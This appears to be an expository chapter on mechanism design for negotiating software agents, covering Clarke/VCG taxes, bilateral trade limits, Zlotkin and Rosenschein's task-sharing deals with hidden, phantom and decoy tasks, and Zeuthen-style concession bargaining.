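In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed these payments as a partial substitute for negotiation between programs. They argued that negotiation serves mainly to reveal the agents' preferences, so agents need less of it if a vote can reveal them. In one of their examples, five agents choose among three possible states of the world. The third state wins with a total of 29, against −19 and −10. Without the second agent, the first state would have won by 12, so that agent pays a tax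 of 12. The fourth agent pays 9 for a similar reason, and the other three pay nothing.

The tax gives a program a reason to report its values honestly, but someone still has to decide what those values are. Ephrati and Rosenschein tried three ways of setting them on a puzzle in which three agents want different arrangements of the same blocks. If agents give full value to arrangements that meet their whole goal and none to the rest, the third agent's preferred arrangement wins and that agent pays a tax of 3. If partial success counts too, the same arrangement wins, but the tax falls to 1.5. The third method subtracts the cost of the moves an agent would still need to reach its goal. The result is a compromise one move away from each agent's goal, and nobody pays any tax.

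Agents can also lie before the vote, when the list of options is drawn up. Ephrati and Rosenschein wanted to generate this list from the agents' declared goals. They found that if the generator also picked the best compromise, an agent could gain by declaring a goal it did not have. Similarly, if agents that benefit more from the decision have to do more of the work of carrying it out, they have reason to hide how much they benefit, so the shares of work have to be fixed in advance.

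Ephrati and Rosenschein later extended the proposal in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996). Another follow-up, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, acknowledges two drawbacks of the tax. Agents have to give up all privacy about their preferences, and a central agent has to count the votes.

### Why the money has to leave

Splitting A's $25 equally between B and C would give C a reason to lie, although the split seems fair because they lose exactly that much between them. If C claimed a loss of $19 instead of $15, the move would still go ahead by a margin of $1, A would pay $29, and C's half would rise from $12.50 to $14.50. The money has to go somewhere that C's report cannot influence, and if it leaves the group, the result is not Pareto efficient, because the agents could have kept it.

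Ephrati and Rosenschein suggested dividing the agents into voting groups and having each taxed agent pay someone in a different group. It could pay by doing work for the recipient later, so the agents would not need a common currency. This arrangement would require a record of debts, and they wondered whether an agent might keep joining new groups to avoid paying. They also noted that the total tax generally falls as the number of agents grows, because each agent is less likely to change the result. Another possibility is to choose one agent in advance, ignore its preferences and give it the money. If that agent were B, the decision would be the same and B would receive $15 from A. If it were A, the other two would reject a move worth $5 overall.

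No better formula solves the problem in general. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any mechanism that makes honesty dominant and always takes the decision with the largest total value must belong to the class Groves had proposed. Their theorem assumes that an agent's utility is its value for the decision plus the money it receives, and that agents may have any values at all. The payments then have the form

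*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*)

where *h*ᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports.

An example with two agents shows that such payments cannot always add up to zero. Each agent values a project at either +10 or −10, and they carry it out if the total is positive. For the payments to cancel, *h*₁ + *h*₂ must equal the total value of the decision, which is 20 if both values are +10 and 0 in the other three cases. The *h* terms from the case where both values are +10 and the case where both are −10 must therefore add up to 20, and those from the two mixed cases must add up to 0. But *h*₁ depends only on the second agent's value and *h*₂ only on the first's, so both sums contain the same four terms and must be equal, which is a contradiction.

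In *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, Holmström (1979) showed that assuming less varied preferences rarely gives a rule-maker new kinds of payment to use. The Groves payments remain the only ones that work if, for any two valuations an agent might have, it might also have any weighted average of them. Holmström called this result negative because the payments need not sum to zero.

The payments can also be too small. Suppose three companies are considering building a shared link that costs $100 and is worth $40 to each of them. They should build it, because its total value to them is $120. Each company pays the $20 of the cost that the other two companies' combined value of $80 doesn't cover, so the three payments raise only $60. Nisan shows that no mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can always make the right decision here, keep participation voluntary and recover the cost.

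### Overpaying, underselling and collusion

In larger problems, honest bidding can cost the buyer much more than 2 cents. Nisan describes a buyer who needs a route to send a message through a network whose links have different owners. Suppose the cheapest route has three links that cost $1 each, and the only alternative costs $10. If any one of the three links were missing, the buyer would have to take the $10 route, so under VCG each owner receives $10 minus the $2 cost of the other two links, or $8. The buyer pays $24 in total, although the route costs $3 and the alternative costs $10.

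A seller can do equally badly. A company might auction two hours on a computer to three agents. Agent A needs both hours and values the pair at $10, while B and C each need one hour and value it at $10. B and C win. Without B, A and C could get at most $10 of value between them. They get the same total with B present, because C's hour is worth $10 to C, so B does the others no harm and pays nothing. The same is true of C, so the seller receives nothing, although A would have paid up to $10.

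Groups can exploit this. Suppose an hour is worth only $4 to B and to C. If everyone is honest, A wins and pays $8. But if B and C both claim $10, they each win an hour and pay nothing. Neither could have gained by lying alone, since winning would have cost $6. A single bidder could do the same thing by using two names.

The telephone auction is also vulnerable to collusion. If AT&T agrees to stay out, MCI receives Sprint's bid of 23 cents instead of AT&T's 20, and MCI and AT&T can share the extra 3 cents. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for each program acting separately, but this does not stop the programs' owners from making a deal. According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), collusion is probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue.

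### One buyer and one seller

Even when agents don't collude, getting them to reveal private information can be expensive. Suppose a seller values an object at $30 and a buyer values it at $70. Under VCG, the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $70. Both have reason to report their values honestly, but an outsider has to supply the $40 difference.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the result mentioned earlier, that no voluntary mechanism can produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best choice on average when the other side is honest. The proof assumes that the buyer's and seller's values are independent, that both sides care only about their average gain, and that each value can fall anywhere within a known range, where the two ranges overlap.

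Suppose a seller values an item at $0 or $90 and a buyer values it at $10 or $100, with all four combinations equally likely. They should trade unless the seller's value is $90 and the buyer's is $10. A $100 buyer who claimed to be a $10 buyer would trade half the time, with the $0 seller, and pay at most $10 on average when they did. That lie would bring an expected gain of at least $45, so honesty must bring at least as much. By the same reasoning, a $0 seller must also expect at least $45. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the buyer and seller together need an average gain of at least $45. But the three possible trades create gains of $10, $100 and $10, and the fourth case creates none, for an average of $30. An outsider would have to add an average of at least $15 to cover the difference.

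The assumption about ranges matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a counterexample in which the seller's value is $1 or $4 and the buyer's is $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, because only the $1 seller and the $3 buyer can gain from trading.

In the double auction described earlier, where both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy of $16.67 on average. That is as much as the trades themselves are worth. Without a subsidy, the results depend on the rules:

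| Rule | When they trade | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized VCG | the buyer's value is higher | $16.67 |
| Double auction, best equilibrium | the buyer's value is at least $25 higher | $14.06 |
| Fixed price of $50 | the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's above | $12.50 |
| Broker who maximizes profit | the buyer's value is at least $50 higher | $8.33 |

The best unsubsidized rule loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade. A fixed price loses 25%, but it makes honest bidding a dominant strategy and requires almost nothing of the programmer. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price can limit the loss to at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

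The traders fare worst under the broker's rule because the broker keeps half of the $8.33 as profit. For example, a buyer with a value of $70 would pay $60, a seller with a value of $10 would receive $20, and the broker would keep the remaining $40. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both traders under this rule, so a mechanism that rewards honest programs may still mainly serve the party that wrote it.

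## Sharing tasks without payments: when lying stops paying

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also looked for rules that discourage lying without using payments, so that no money has to leave the group. Their agents each start with a list of jobs and can swap jobs before starting work. An agent gains if it ends up with less work than it brought. Each agent alone knows its original list, and it can lie by leaving jobs off or adding false ones.

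### Tasks, deals and savings

A task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function *c*, which gives the cost of carrying out any finite set of tasks. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and the empty set costs nothing. In an encounter, each agent starts with a set of tasks it must complete, *T*₁ for agent 1 and *T*₂ for agent 2.

In the postmen domain, two agents collect letters at a post office, deliver them and walk back. The work required to deliver a set of letters is the length of the shortest round trip that visits every address. The letters weigh nothing, so a postman who is already passing an address can deliver the other's letter there without walking any farther. The postmen cannot get in each other's way, and either could deliver all the letters alone.

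The agents can redistribute the letters before they set out. A deal (*D*₁, *D*₂) gives agent 1 the tasks in *D*₁ and agent 2 those in *D*₂, and together the two sets must cover everything in *T*₁ and *T*₂. If the agents fail to agree, each does its own work, which is the conflict deal (*T*₁, *T*₂). An agent's utility is the cost that a deal saves it:

*u*ᵢ = *c*(*T*ᵢ) − *c*(*D*ᵢ)

A postman whose round shrinks from five miles to three has a utility of 2. The conflict deal gives both agents a utility of zero, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it with more work than it started with.

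Many deals may leave both agents better off, so the protocol must include a rule for choosing one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume a rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' savings, *u*₁ × *u*₂. Savings of 5 miles and 1 mile give a product of 5, while savings of 3 miles each give 9. The rule therefore tends to select even splits, although it would pick savings of 4 and 3 over savings of 3 and 3. If several deals tie for the largest product, the rule picks the one with the largest total saving, and it breaks any remaining tie at random. The agents might reach this deal through a series of offers or by a single calculation, but the choice of method doesn't affect whether an agent can gain by lying.

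The rule comes from John Nash, who proved in 1950 that it is the only one to satisfy five conditions for a fair bargain. Neither side does worse than it would without an agreement, no other deal would help one side without hurting the other, and two sides in identical positions do equally well. The result also does not depend on the units in which either side measures its utility, and removing options the sides would not have chosen does not change it. But Nash assumed a continuous range of possible deals, and a bag of letters can be divided in only a finite number of ways.

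### A letter that stays in the bag

Suppose the postmen's road is a loop of 8 miles, with the post office at mile 0 and an address at each mile mark from 1 to 7. Agent 1 has letters for miles 1 and 5, and agent 2 has one for mile 4. Agent 1 would have to walk 8 miles to deliver its own letters and return to the post office. Agent 2 would also have to walk 8 miles, because mile 4 is halfway around the loop.

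However they divide the three letters, one of them still has to walk 8 miles, so the product of their savings is never above zero. The agents break the tie by choosing a deal with the largest total saving, in which one agent walks around the loop with all the letters and the other stays at the post office. They toss a coin to decide who goes, so each has an expected walk of 4 miles.

This assumes that both agents know all the letters. If the bags are opaque, the agents have to announce their letters before making a deal, and agent 1 might announce only the one for mile 5. That address is 3 miles from the post office by the shorter way, so agent 1 appears to need only a 6-mile round trip and can refuse any deal that would send it around the whole loop. The only deal that leaves no gain unused is for agent 2 to deliver both announced letters. Agent 2 walks 8 miles, as it would have done alone,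 while agent 1 secretly walks to mile 1 and back, covering 2 miles instead of an expected 4.

### A letter that does not exist

An agent can also exaggerate its work. Suppose one road leads 2 miles west from the post office to an address, and another leads 1 mile east to a second. Each agent has letters for both addresses and would walk 6 miles alone. Under the product rule, each takes one road and a coin decides who gets the short one, so each expects to walk 3 miles.

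Agent 1 now pretends to have another letter, for a house 4 miles out on the eastern road. Agent 2 would have to walk 8 miles to deliver it, which is more than its whole round, so agent 1 has to keep it. Since agent 1 is apparently going that way anyway, it also takes both letters for the nearer eastern address, and agent 2 goes west. Agent 1 walks 1 mile, delivers the real letters and walks back, for a total of 2 miles.

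Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the invented letter a phantom task and the one left in the bag a hidden task. In this example, agent 2 never finds out about the phantom task because it cannot check whether agent 1 went to the distant house.

### Tossing a weighted coin

Both lies exploit the small number of ways to divide the letters. A slightly different list can make the result jump from a fair toss to a deal that always favors the liar. The rule-maker can remove these jumps by letting the agents negotiate over probabilities. In a mixed deal, agent 1 takes *D*₁ and agent 2 takes *D*₂ with probability *p*, and they swap sets with probability 1 − *p*. A deal without a probability is called a pure deal.

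An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one set contains every task and the other is empty. Agent 1 does everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that allowing only these deals loses nothing on average, provided that doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Under this condition, any mixed deal that cannot be improved for one agent without making the other worse off has an all-or-nothing equivalent with the same average value for each agent.

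Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the costs of the two declared lists, and *C* the cost of all the declared tasks together. Somebody always does everything, so the expected savings add up to *C*₁ + *C*₂ − *C* whatever the value of *p*. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. The product rule therefore requires

*C*₁ − *pC* = *C*₂ − (1 − *p*)*C*

and solving for *p* gives

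*p* = 1/2 + (*C*₁ − *C*₂)/(2*C*)

The agent that brings more work is more likely to have to do all of it.

On the loop, honest agents have *C*₁ = *C*₂ = *C* = 8, so *p* is 1/2 and each has an expected walk of 4 miles, as before. If agent 1 hides the letter for mile 1, *C*₁ falls to 6 and *p* to 3/8. When the coin goes against agent 1, it walks the whole loop and delivers the hidden letter on the way. When the coin goes in its favor, it still has to walk 2 miles to deliver that letter. Its expected walk is

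3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles

so agent 1 would have done better to announce the letter.

The phantom letter leaves agent 1 even worse off. It raises *C*₁ and *C* to 12 while *C*₂ stays at 6, so *p* rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The real letters take 6 miles to deliver, so agent 1's expected walk rises from 3 miles to 4.5. Agent 1 also risks exposure, because a quarter of the time agent 2 has to deliver everything and asks for a letter that agent 1 cannot produce.

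### A letter written on demand

A liar can avoid being caught if it can produce the false task on request. For example, a postman could write a sweepstakes notice addressed to whoever lives at the house. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a decoy task, and it can benefit the liar even under all-or-nothing deals.

In their example, three routes connect the post office to a square. The long route is 4 miles and has three addresses on the way, the middle route is 3 miles and has two, and the short route is 2 miles and has one. Agent 1 has letters for the square and the long route, which it can deliver in 6 miles by going out by the long route and returning by the short one. Agent 2 has letters for the middle route, which it can deliver in 4 miles. One agent could deliver everything in 7 miles by going out by the long route and returning by the middle one.

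| | Honest | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared cost for agent 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Declared cost for agent 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Declared cost of everything | 7 | 9 |
| Chance that agent 1 does everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Agent 1's expected walk, in miles | 4.50 | 4.28 |
| Agent 2's expected walk, in miles | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Agent 1's decoy is a letter for the address on the short route. Agent 1 would pass that address on its own round, so the distance it declares does not change, but anyone delivering all the letters would need a 2-mile detour to get there. When agent 1 has to deliver them all, it skips the detour because it knows the letter is worthless. When agent 2 has to, it makes the detour. On average, the lie shortens agent 1's travel by about a fifth of a mile and lengthens agent 2's by a mile.

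This works because the decoy increases *C* without changing *C*₁ − *C*₂, so the formula gives a *p* closer to 1/2. That helps the agent with more work and would hurt the agent with less. A liar does not need to know where the other agent's letters are going. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that if an agent knows only that its own tasks require more work than the other's, it can always add decoys along its own route that may help it and can never harm it. A programmer could build this trick into an agent as standard.

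### Why the shape of the cost function matters

Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how the costs of different tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three properties, each stricter than the one before.

A cost function is subadditive if, for any two sets of tasks *X* and *Y*,

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*)

Postmen who return to the post office always have such costs, since one of them could make both rounds in turn. This is not always true if they may go home after the last delivery. If two addresses are each a mile from the post office in opposite directions, two postmen would walk 1 mile each, but a single postman would walk 3 miles to visit both. The all-or-nothing deal would then be worse for the pair than doing their own work.

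A cost function is concave if adding tasks to a larger set never costs more than adding them to a smaller set inside it. If *Y* contains everything in *X*, then for any further tasks *Z*,

*c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*)

The town with three routes violates this, because the decoy adds no distance to agent 1's round but adds 2 miles to the round that covers all the letters. Road networks without loops always satisfy it. On those roads, an extra address adds twice its distance from the nearest point the postman already visits, and a longer list of letters never moves that point farther away.

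Zlotkin and Rosenschein also classify database queries as concave, but this depends on how one counts operations. Suppose one query asks for women earning over $50,000, another asks for women with more than three children, and each condition takes one operation. An agent with only the first query needs two operations. It could answer a third query, for everybody earning over $50,000, with no extra operations by applying the salary condition before selecting the women. The first two queries together take three operations if they share the list of women, and the third query then adds a fourth. The third query therefore adds more operations to the larger set, so an agent with more work than its partner could use it as a decoy.

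A cost function is modular if only the overlap between two sets of tasks produces a saving:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*)

Costs are modular, for example, when two agents send faxes around the world and pay only to connect to each destination. If both have faxes for Paris, they can share one connection, but connecting to Paris does not make connecting to Rome any cheaper. Costs are also modular for postmen when each address is on its own road from the post office. If a road branches, the costs may be concave without being modular, because a postman walking to a distant house passes a nearer one on the way.

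### Which lies pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein tabulated the results for two agents using the product rule. In the version below, "can pay" means that in at least one encounter, an agent gains by telling that kind of lie. "Penalty" means that the lie always risks discovery, so a large enough penalty deters it. Asterisks mark results that do not hold as published.

| Cost function | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
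|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | never pays* | penalty | can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | can pay | penalty | can pay |
| Concave | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | never pays* | never pays | never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | Pure | can pay | never pays | never pays |
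| Modular | All-or-nothing | never pays* | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |

In concave domains, an agent gains nothing by inventing tasks, because they do not reduce the other agent's share of the saving. Suppose agent 1 adds some false tasks to its list under all-or-nothing deals. They raise *C*₁ and, because the costs are concave, raise *C* by no more than the same amount. The declared saving *C*₁ + *C*₂ − *C* therefore does not shrink, and neither does agent 2's half of it. Agent 2 really does save at least that half, even if it has to carry out some decoys. The true total saving cannot grow, because the real tasks still cost just as much, so agent 1 cannot get more than it would by telling the truth.

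In modular domains, an agent gains nothing by inventing tasks, even under pure deals. The phantom letter on the eastern road helped agent 1 because being assigned that letter also got it the nearer eastern address. With faxes, falsely claiming to have one for Tokyo does not help an agent get the cheap connections.

Hiding tasks is harder to deter. On the roads with addresses 2 miles west and 1 mile east, agent 1 could have announced only its western letter. It would then appear to have a 4-mile round, and the pure deal with the largest product would always send it east and agent 2 west. Agent 1 would walk 2 miles instead of an expected 3, and it could deliver its hidden eastern letter on that trip.

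General mixed deals can also reward lying. Suppose there are six addresses, A to F, each a mile from the post office on its own road. Agent 1 has letters for all of them except B, and agent 2 for all of them except F. If both are honest, each walks 6 miles on average. If agent 1 hides its letter for A, they can agree that it will serve A and F with probability 3/4, and the other four addresses with probability 1/4. Agent 1 walks 4 miles in the first case and 10 in the second, when it must make an extra trip to A to deliver the hidden letter. Its average is 5.5 miles, half a mile less than if it had been honest.

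### The busier agent can still hide work

Under all-or-nothing deals, the agent with less work has no reason to hide a task, but the agent with more work can have one. This contradicts the published table, as a fax example shows. Suppose a connection to Tokyo costs $6, and connections to Paris and Rome cost $2 each. Agent 1 has faxes for all three cities and agent 2 has faxes for Paris and Rome. Separately, they would pay $10 and $4, and one agent could send everything for $10. If both are honest, agent 1 sends everything with probability *p* = 1/2 + 6/20 = 0.8. Agent 1 then pays $8 on average and agent 2 pays $2, so each saves $2.

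Suppose agent 1 hides its fax for Paris. Its declared cost falls to $8, but the cost of all the declared faxes remains $10, because agent 2 still needs the connection to Paris. The probability *p* falls to 1/2 + 4/20 = 0.7. When agent 1 has to send everything, the hidden fax goes out over a connection it is paying for anyway. When agent 2 sends everything, agent 1 has to spend $2 on its own call to Paris. Its average cost is

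0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $2 = $7.60

which is 40 cents less than it would have paid if it had been honest. Agent 2's average cost rises from $2 to $3.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof that an agent never gains by hiding tasks contains a step that is valid only if the liar has no more work than the other agent. Their result for concave domains, which covers every kind of lie, has the same exception. The part about phantom and decoy tasks still holds, because the argument about agent 2's share does not depend on who has more work.

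The size of the gain is easy to work out for modular costs. If both agents have a task of cost *h* and one hides it, the liar's expected share of the joint work falls by *h*/2. In return, the liar has to pay *h* itself whenever the other agent does the joint work, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. On balance it gains

*h*/2 − (1 − *p*)*h* = *h*(*p* − 1/2)

where *p* is the probability after the lie. This is positive if the liar still appears to be the busier agent. If it turns out that the other agent did not have the task, hiding it makes no difference to the liar's average cost. A programmer whose owner usually has more work could therefore write an agent that routinely hides small jobs and would rarely lose by it. On the loop, agent 1's lie failed because it made agent 1 look like the less busy of the two.

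A penalty might solve the problem, as it does for phantom tasks. Once agent 2 has taken on the whole job, agent 1 should have no reason to call Paris, so a separate call would reveal the lie. This happens 30% of the time, so a fine of more than $1.33 would outweigh the gain of 40 cents. But somebody would have to see agent 1's telephone bill to detect the call, whereas agent 2 can expose a phantom task by asking for it.

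The weighted coin has much the same weakness as payments that always add up to zero, because it only shifts costs from one agent to the other.

### What the agents have to accept

The framework works only if agents can be held to their deals, because an all-or-nothing deal is fair only before the coin lands. In the honest version of the fax example, agent 2 has a 20% chance of having to pay $10, when sending its own faxes would have cost it $4. If it loses the toss, it would rather walk away. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that it cannot, because the agents announce their deal publicly and somebody else can enforce it.

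They also assume that agents care only about average cost. An owner with $5 to spend today could not accept a deal that might cost $10, however good it is on average. One agent also can't always do all the work. The postmen can carry any number of letters and have no deadline, but a courier with a small van or a promised delivery time might need the other agent to do part of the work, even if splitting it costs more in total.

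Good and bad luck may even out for agents that meet every morning, but repeated meetings change the problem. The formal model deals with one encounter at a time, so an agent has no reputation to protect and no memory of what the other agent brought yesterday. Repeated meetings would give agents a reason to protect their reputations. They would also show each programmer which of the two owners tends to have more work, which an agent needs to know to benefit from a decoy or a hidden task.

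The cost function also has to be public and the same for both agents. The postmen share a map, so each can misreport only its list of letters. If one postman had a bicycle and the other did not know, it could exaggerate how tiring its round was, and the table does not cover such lies. In the telephone auction, by contrast, the rules had to get the carriers to reveal their true costs.

Choosing *p* doesn't require both agents to value a mile equally. If walking a mile bothers agent 2 twice as much as agent 1, the product of their savings doubles for every deal, so the choice of *p* stays the same. A common scale matters only for claims about the total saving and for ties broken by comparing totals, such as the one on the loop.

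*Rules of Encounter* also assumes that the programmers' representatives have met and chosen a protocol. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz, who reviewed the book in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2, 1995), had worked with Edmund Durfee and David Wehe on a method that does not require such a meeting. Their agents choose what to do by modeling how other agents will decide, including how those agents model them. This approach suits machines that meet without agreed rules.

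Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted their protocols to make such guessing unnecessary. But when agents share faxes under all-or-nothing deals without a penalty, a programmer still has reason to estimate how much work the other agent will bring.

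## Bargaining steps and conflicting goals

The postmen's product rule determines which deal they reach. They can calculate that deal directly or haggle their way to it, starting with deals that suit themselves and gradually giving way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote rules for this haggling in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989) and later named them the monotonic concession protocol.

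### Offers that cannot be taken back

The two agents bargain in rounds, making their offers at the same time. In the first round, each can propose any deal. In each later round, an agent either repeats its last offer or concedes by making an offer the other agent likes better. The agents reach agreement when one of them likes the other's offer at least as much as its own. If both do, they toss a coin to choose between the two offers. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends in conflict and both get a utility of zero.

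Bargaining over a finite number of deals must end, because each concession is an offer that the other agent ranks higher than the one before. Endriss (2006) points out in *Bilateral Negotiation* that an agent needs only its own utility function to check that its opponent has conceded, but must know its opponent's utility function to make a concession itself.

With three or more agents, it is less clear what counts as a concession. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, compares seven definitions. Under the weakest, a new offer has to be better for only one opponent, so an agent could alternate forever between two offers that favor different opponents.

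### Who should give way

An agent that concedes too readily gets a poor deal, and one that never concedes risks getting nothing. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that each side should compare how much it has to lose. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

Suppose agent 1's own offer would save it $10 and agent 2's offer would save it $2. If agent 1 holds out, it saves $10 if agent 2 gives in and nothing if agent 2 refuses. Holding out is worthwhile as long as the chance of a refusal is below (10 − 2)/10, or 80%, which is agent 1's risk. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent with the lower risk concedes, and both concede if their risks are equal. A concession should be just large enough to make the other agent's risk the lower one.

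Suppose the two agents can choose among five deals.

| Deal | Agent 1 saves | Agent 2 saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $1 | 10 |
| B | $9 | $3 | 27 |
| C | $7 | $5 | 35 |
| D | $5 | $6 | 30 |
| E | $2 | $8 | 16 |

Each starts with its own favorite, and the bargaining goes as follows.

| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Agent 1's risk | Agent 2's risk | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
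| 1 | A | E | 0.80 | 0.88 | Agent 1 |
| 2 | B | E | 0.78 | 0.63 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | B | D | 0.44 | 0.50 | Agent 1 |
| 4 | C | D | 0.29 | 0.17 | Agent 2 |
| 5 | C | C | – | – | Agreement |

They settle on C, which has the largest product. This is no coincidence. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the current offers, agent 1's risk is no higher than agent 2's when

1 − *u*₁(*x*₂)/*u*₁(*x*₁) ≤ 1 − *u*₂(*x*₁)/*u*₂(*x*₂)

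which rearranges to

*u*₁(*x*₁) × *u*₂(*x*₁) ≤ *u*₁(*x*₂) × *u*₂(*x*₂)

So the agent whose offer has the smaller product always concedes, and the highest product offered rises until it reaches its maximum. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that two agents following Zeuthen's rule always end at this point, known as the Nash bargaining solution.

Nash's solution measures each agent's gain from the point where talks break down, so an agent does better if it seems to have little to gain. If agent 2 could convince agent 1 that every deal was worth $3 less to agent 2 than it really is, the product of their gains would appear to be 7 × 2 = 14 for C and 5 × 3 = 15 for D. They would settle on D, and agent 2 would save $6 instead of $5.

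### A game of chicken in the last round

Zeuthen's rule is not quite stable. Suppose only two deals remain. One saves agent 1 $6 and agent 2 $2, and the other does the reverse. Each agent demands the deal that favors it, and both have a risk of 2/3, so both should concede. They then toss a coin and save $4 each on average. But if agent 2's programmer knows that agent 1 will concede, agent 2 can repeat its demand and save $6 for certain. If both programmers try this, the agents end up with nothing.

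Zlotkin and Rosenschein repaired the rule by having agents randomize in this situation. In the example, each would concede with probability 1/2. Neither could then gain by changing its strategy alone, but a quarter of such negotiations would fail and the average saving would fall to $3. The repair works even less well in their own example, where each agent has one letter for the same address. Whoever delivers both letters saves nothing, so their formula sets the probability of conceding to zero and the agents never agree.

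There are better ways to avoid the problem. If agents can offer weighted coin tosses as well as plain deals, Zeuthen's original rule is an equilibrium, and both agents save the same amount. The committee could also replace the haggling with a one-step protocol, in which each agent submits a single deal and the deal with the larger product wins, with a coin toss if they tie. An agent can do no better than submit its favorite among the deals with the largest product. Endriss acknowledges that this protocol is simpler, as well as stable and efficient, but studies concessions because they are closer to how people naturally negotiate.

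### When agents can help or block each other

Unlike the postmen, many agents get in each other's way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe such settings as state-oriented domains. An agent's goal is a set of acceptable states of the world, and its actions can have side effects that help or hinder other agents' goals. For example, a husband and wife who share a car and work in different places cannot both drive to work alone. But if she drives to a baseball game at the weekend, she unintentionally clears the garage he wants to use as a workshop.

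The main example is a version of the blocks world, a standard test problem in artificial intelligence. Blocks stand in numbered slots on a table, alone or in stacks. An agent can hold one block at a time, and picking up a block or putting it down costs 1. Suppose a white block is in slot 1 and a black one is in slot 2. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent working alone would first have to move the other block out of the way, at a total cost of 4. If each agent picks up one block and puts it down where the other block was, both get what they want at a cost of 2 each.

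This is a joint plan, which gives each agent a role with a known cost. If one role is harder, the agents can toss a weighted coin to decide who takes it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that two agents can find a mutually acceptable deal that meets both goals exactly when some joint plan satisfies two conditions:

- The two roles together cost no more than the agents would spend in total by working alone.
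- The cheaper role costs no more than the smaller of the two amounts they would spend alone.

The second condition matters if, for example, acting alone would cost the agents 1 and 20, and each role in the joint plan costs 5. The plan would save 11 in total, but no coin toss to assign the roles could make it attractive to the first agent, because either role would cost it 5 instead of 1.

Sometimes the agents get in each other's way so much that the first condition fails. Suppose agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 and agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, but neither block may touch the table. Alone, each agent could put its block on top of the other's with 2 units of work. To satisfy both, they have to bring in two gray blocks as bases, and the plan with the least work has one role that takes 6 units and another that takes 2. They may still agree if their goals are important enough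 to them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore replaced the work an agent would do alone with the goal's worth, the most work the agent would do to achieve it. If the goals are worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, the plan leaves a total gain of 1, and the product rule splits it equally. Although their goals mirror each other, agent 1 does 2.5 units of work on average and agent 2 does 5.5, because agent 2 values its goal more.

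### Cooperating first and tossing a coin later

If no state satisfies both agents, they can toss a coin to decide whose goal to achieve. The product rule always makes the coin fair, even if one agent would gain far more than the other, so it does not maximize the total benefit.

The agents can often do better by working together before the toss. In a semi-cooperative deal, they first carry out a joint plan that brings the world to an intermediate state, then toss a coin, and the winner goes on alone to its own goal. In one example, agent 1 wants a block moved from slot 2 to slot 3, and agent 2 wants the same block moved to slot 1. Both also want the two blocks stacked in slot 4 to change places. Each goal is worth 12. For an agent working alone, reversing the stack costs 8 and moving the single block costs 2, for a total of 10.

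If they toss the coin at once, each has an expected utility of

1/2 × (12 − 10) = 1

If they reverse the stack together first, each spends 2 on that whether it wins or loses, and the winner spends another 2. The expected utility is

1/2 × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3

The 1996 paper gives this figure as 4, but that leaves out the loser's share of the work. The figure is 3 under the paper's own definition of utility.

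Agents may prefer such a gamble even when they could achieve both goals. In a larger example, each goal is worth 26, and the cheapest plan that achieves both costs each agent 24 on average, for a gain of 2. The agents could instead do only the work they both want, at a cost of 4 each, and toss a coin for the right to spend another 10 finishing alone. The winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, for an average gain of 4. The gamble is better here because each goal is worth only slightly more than an agent's share of the cost of achieving both. If each goal were worth more than 30, achieving both would be better.

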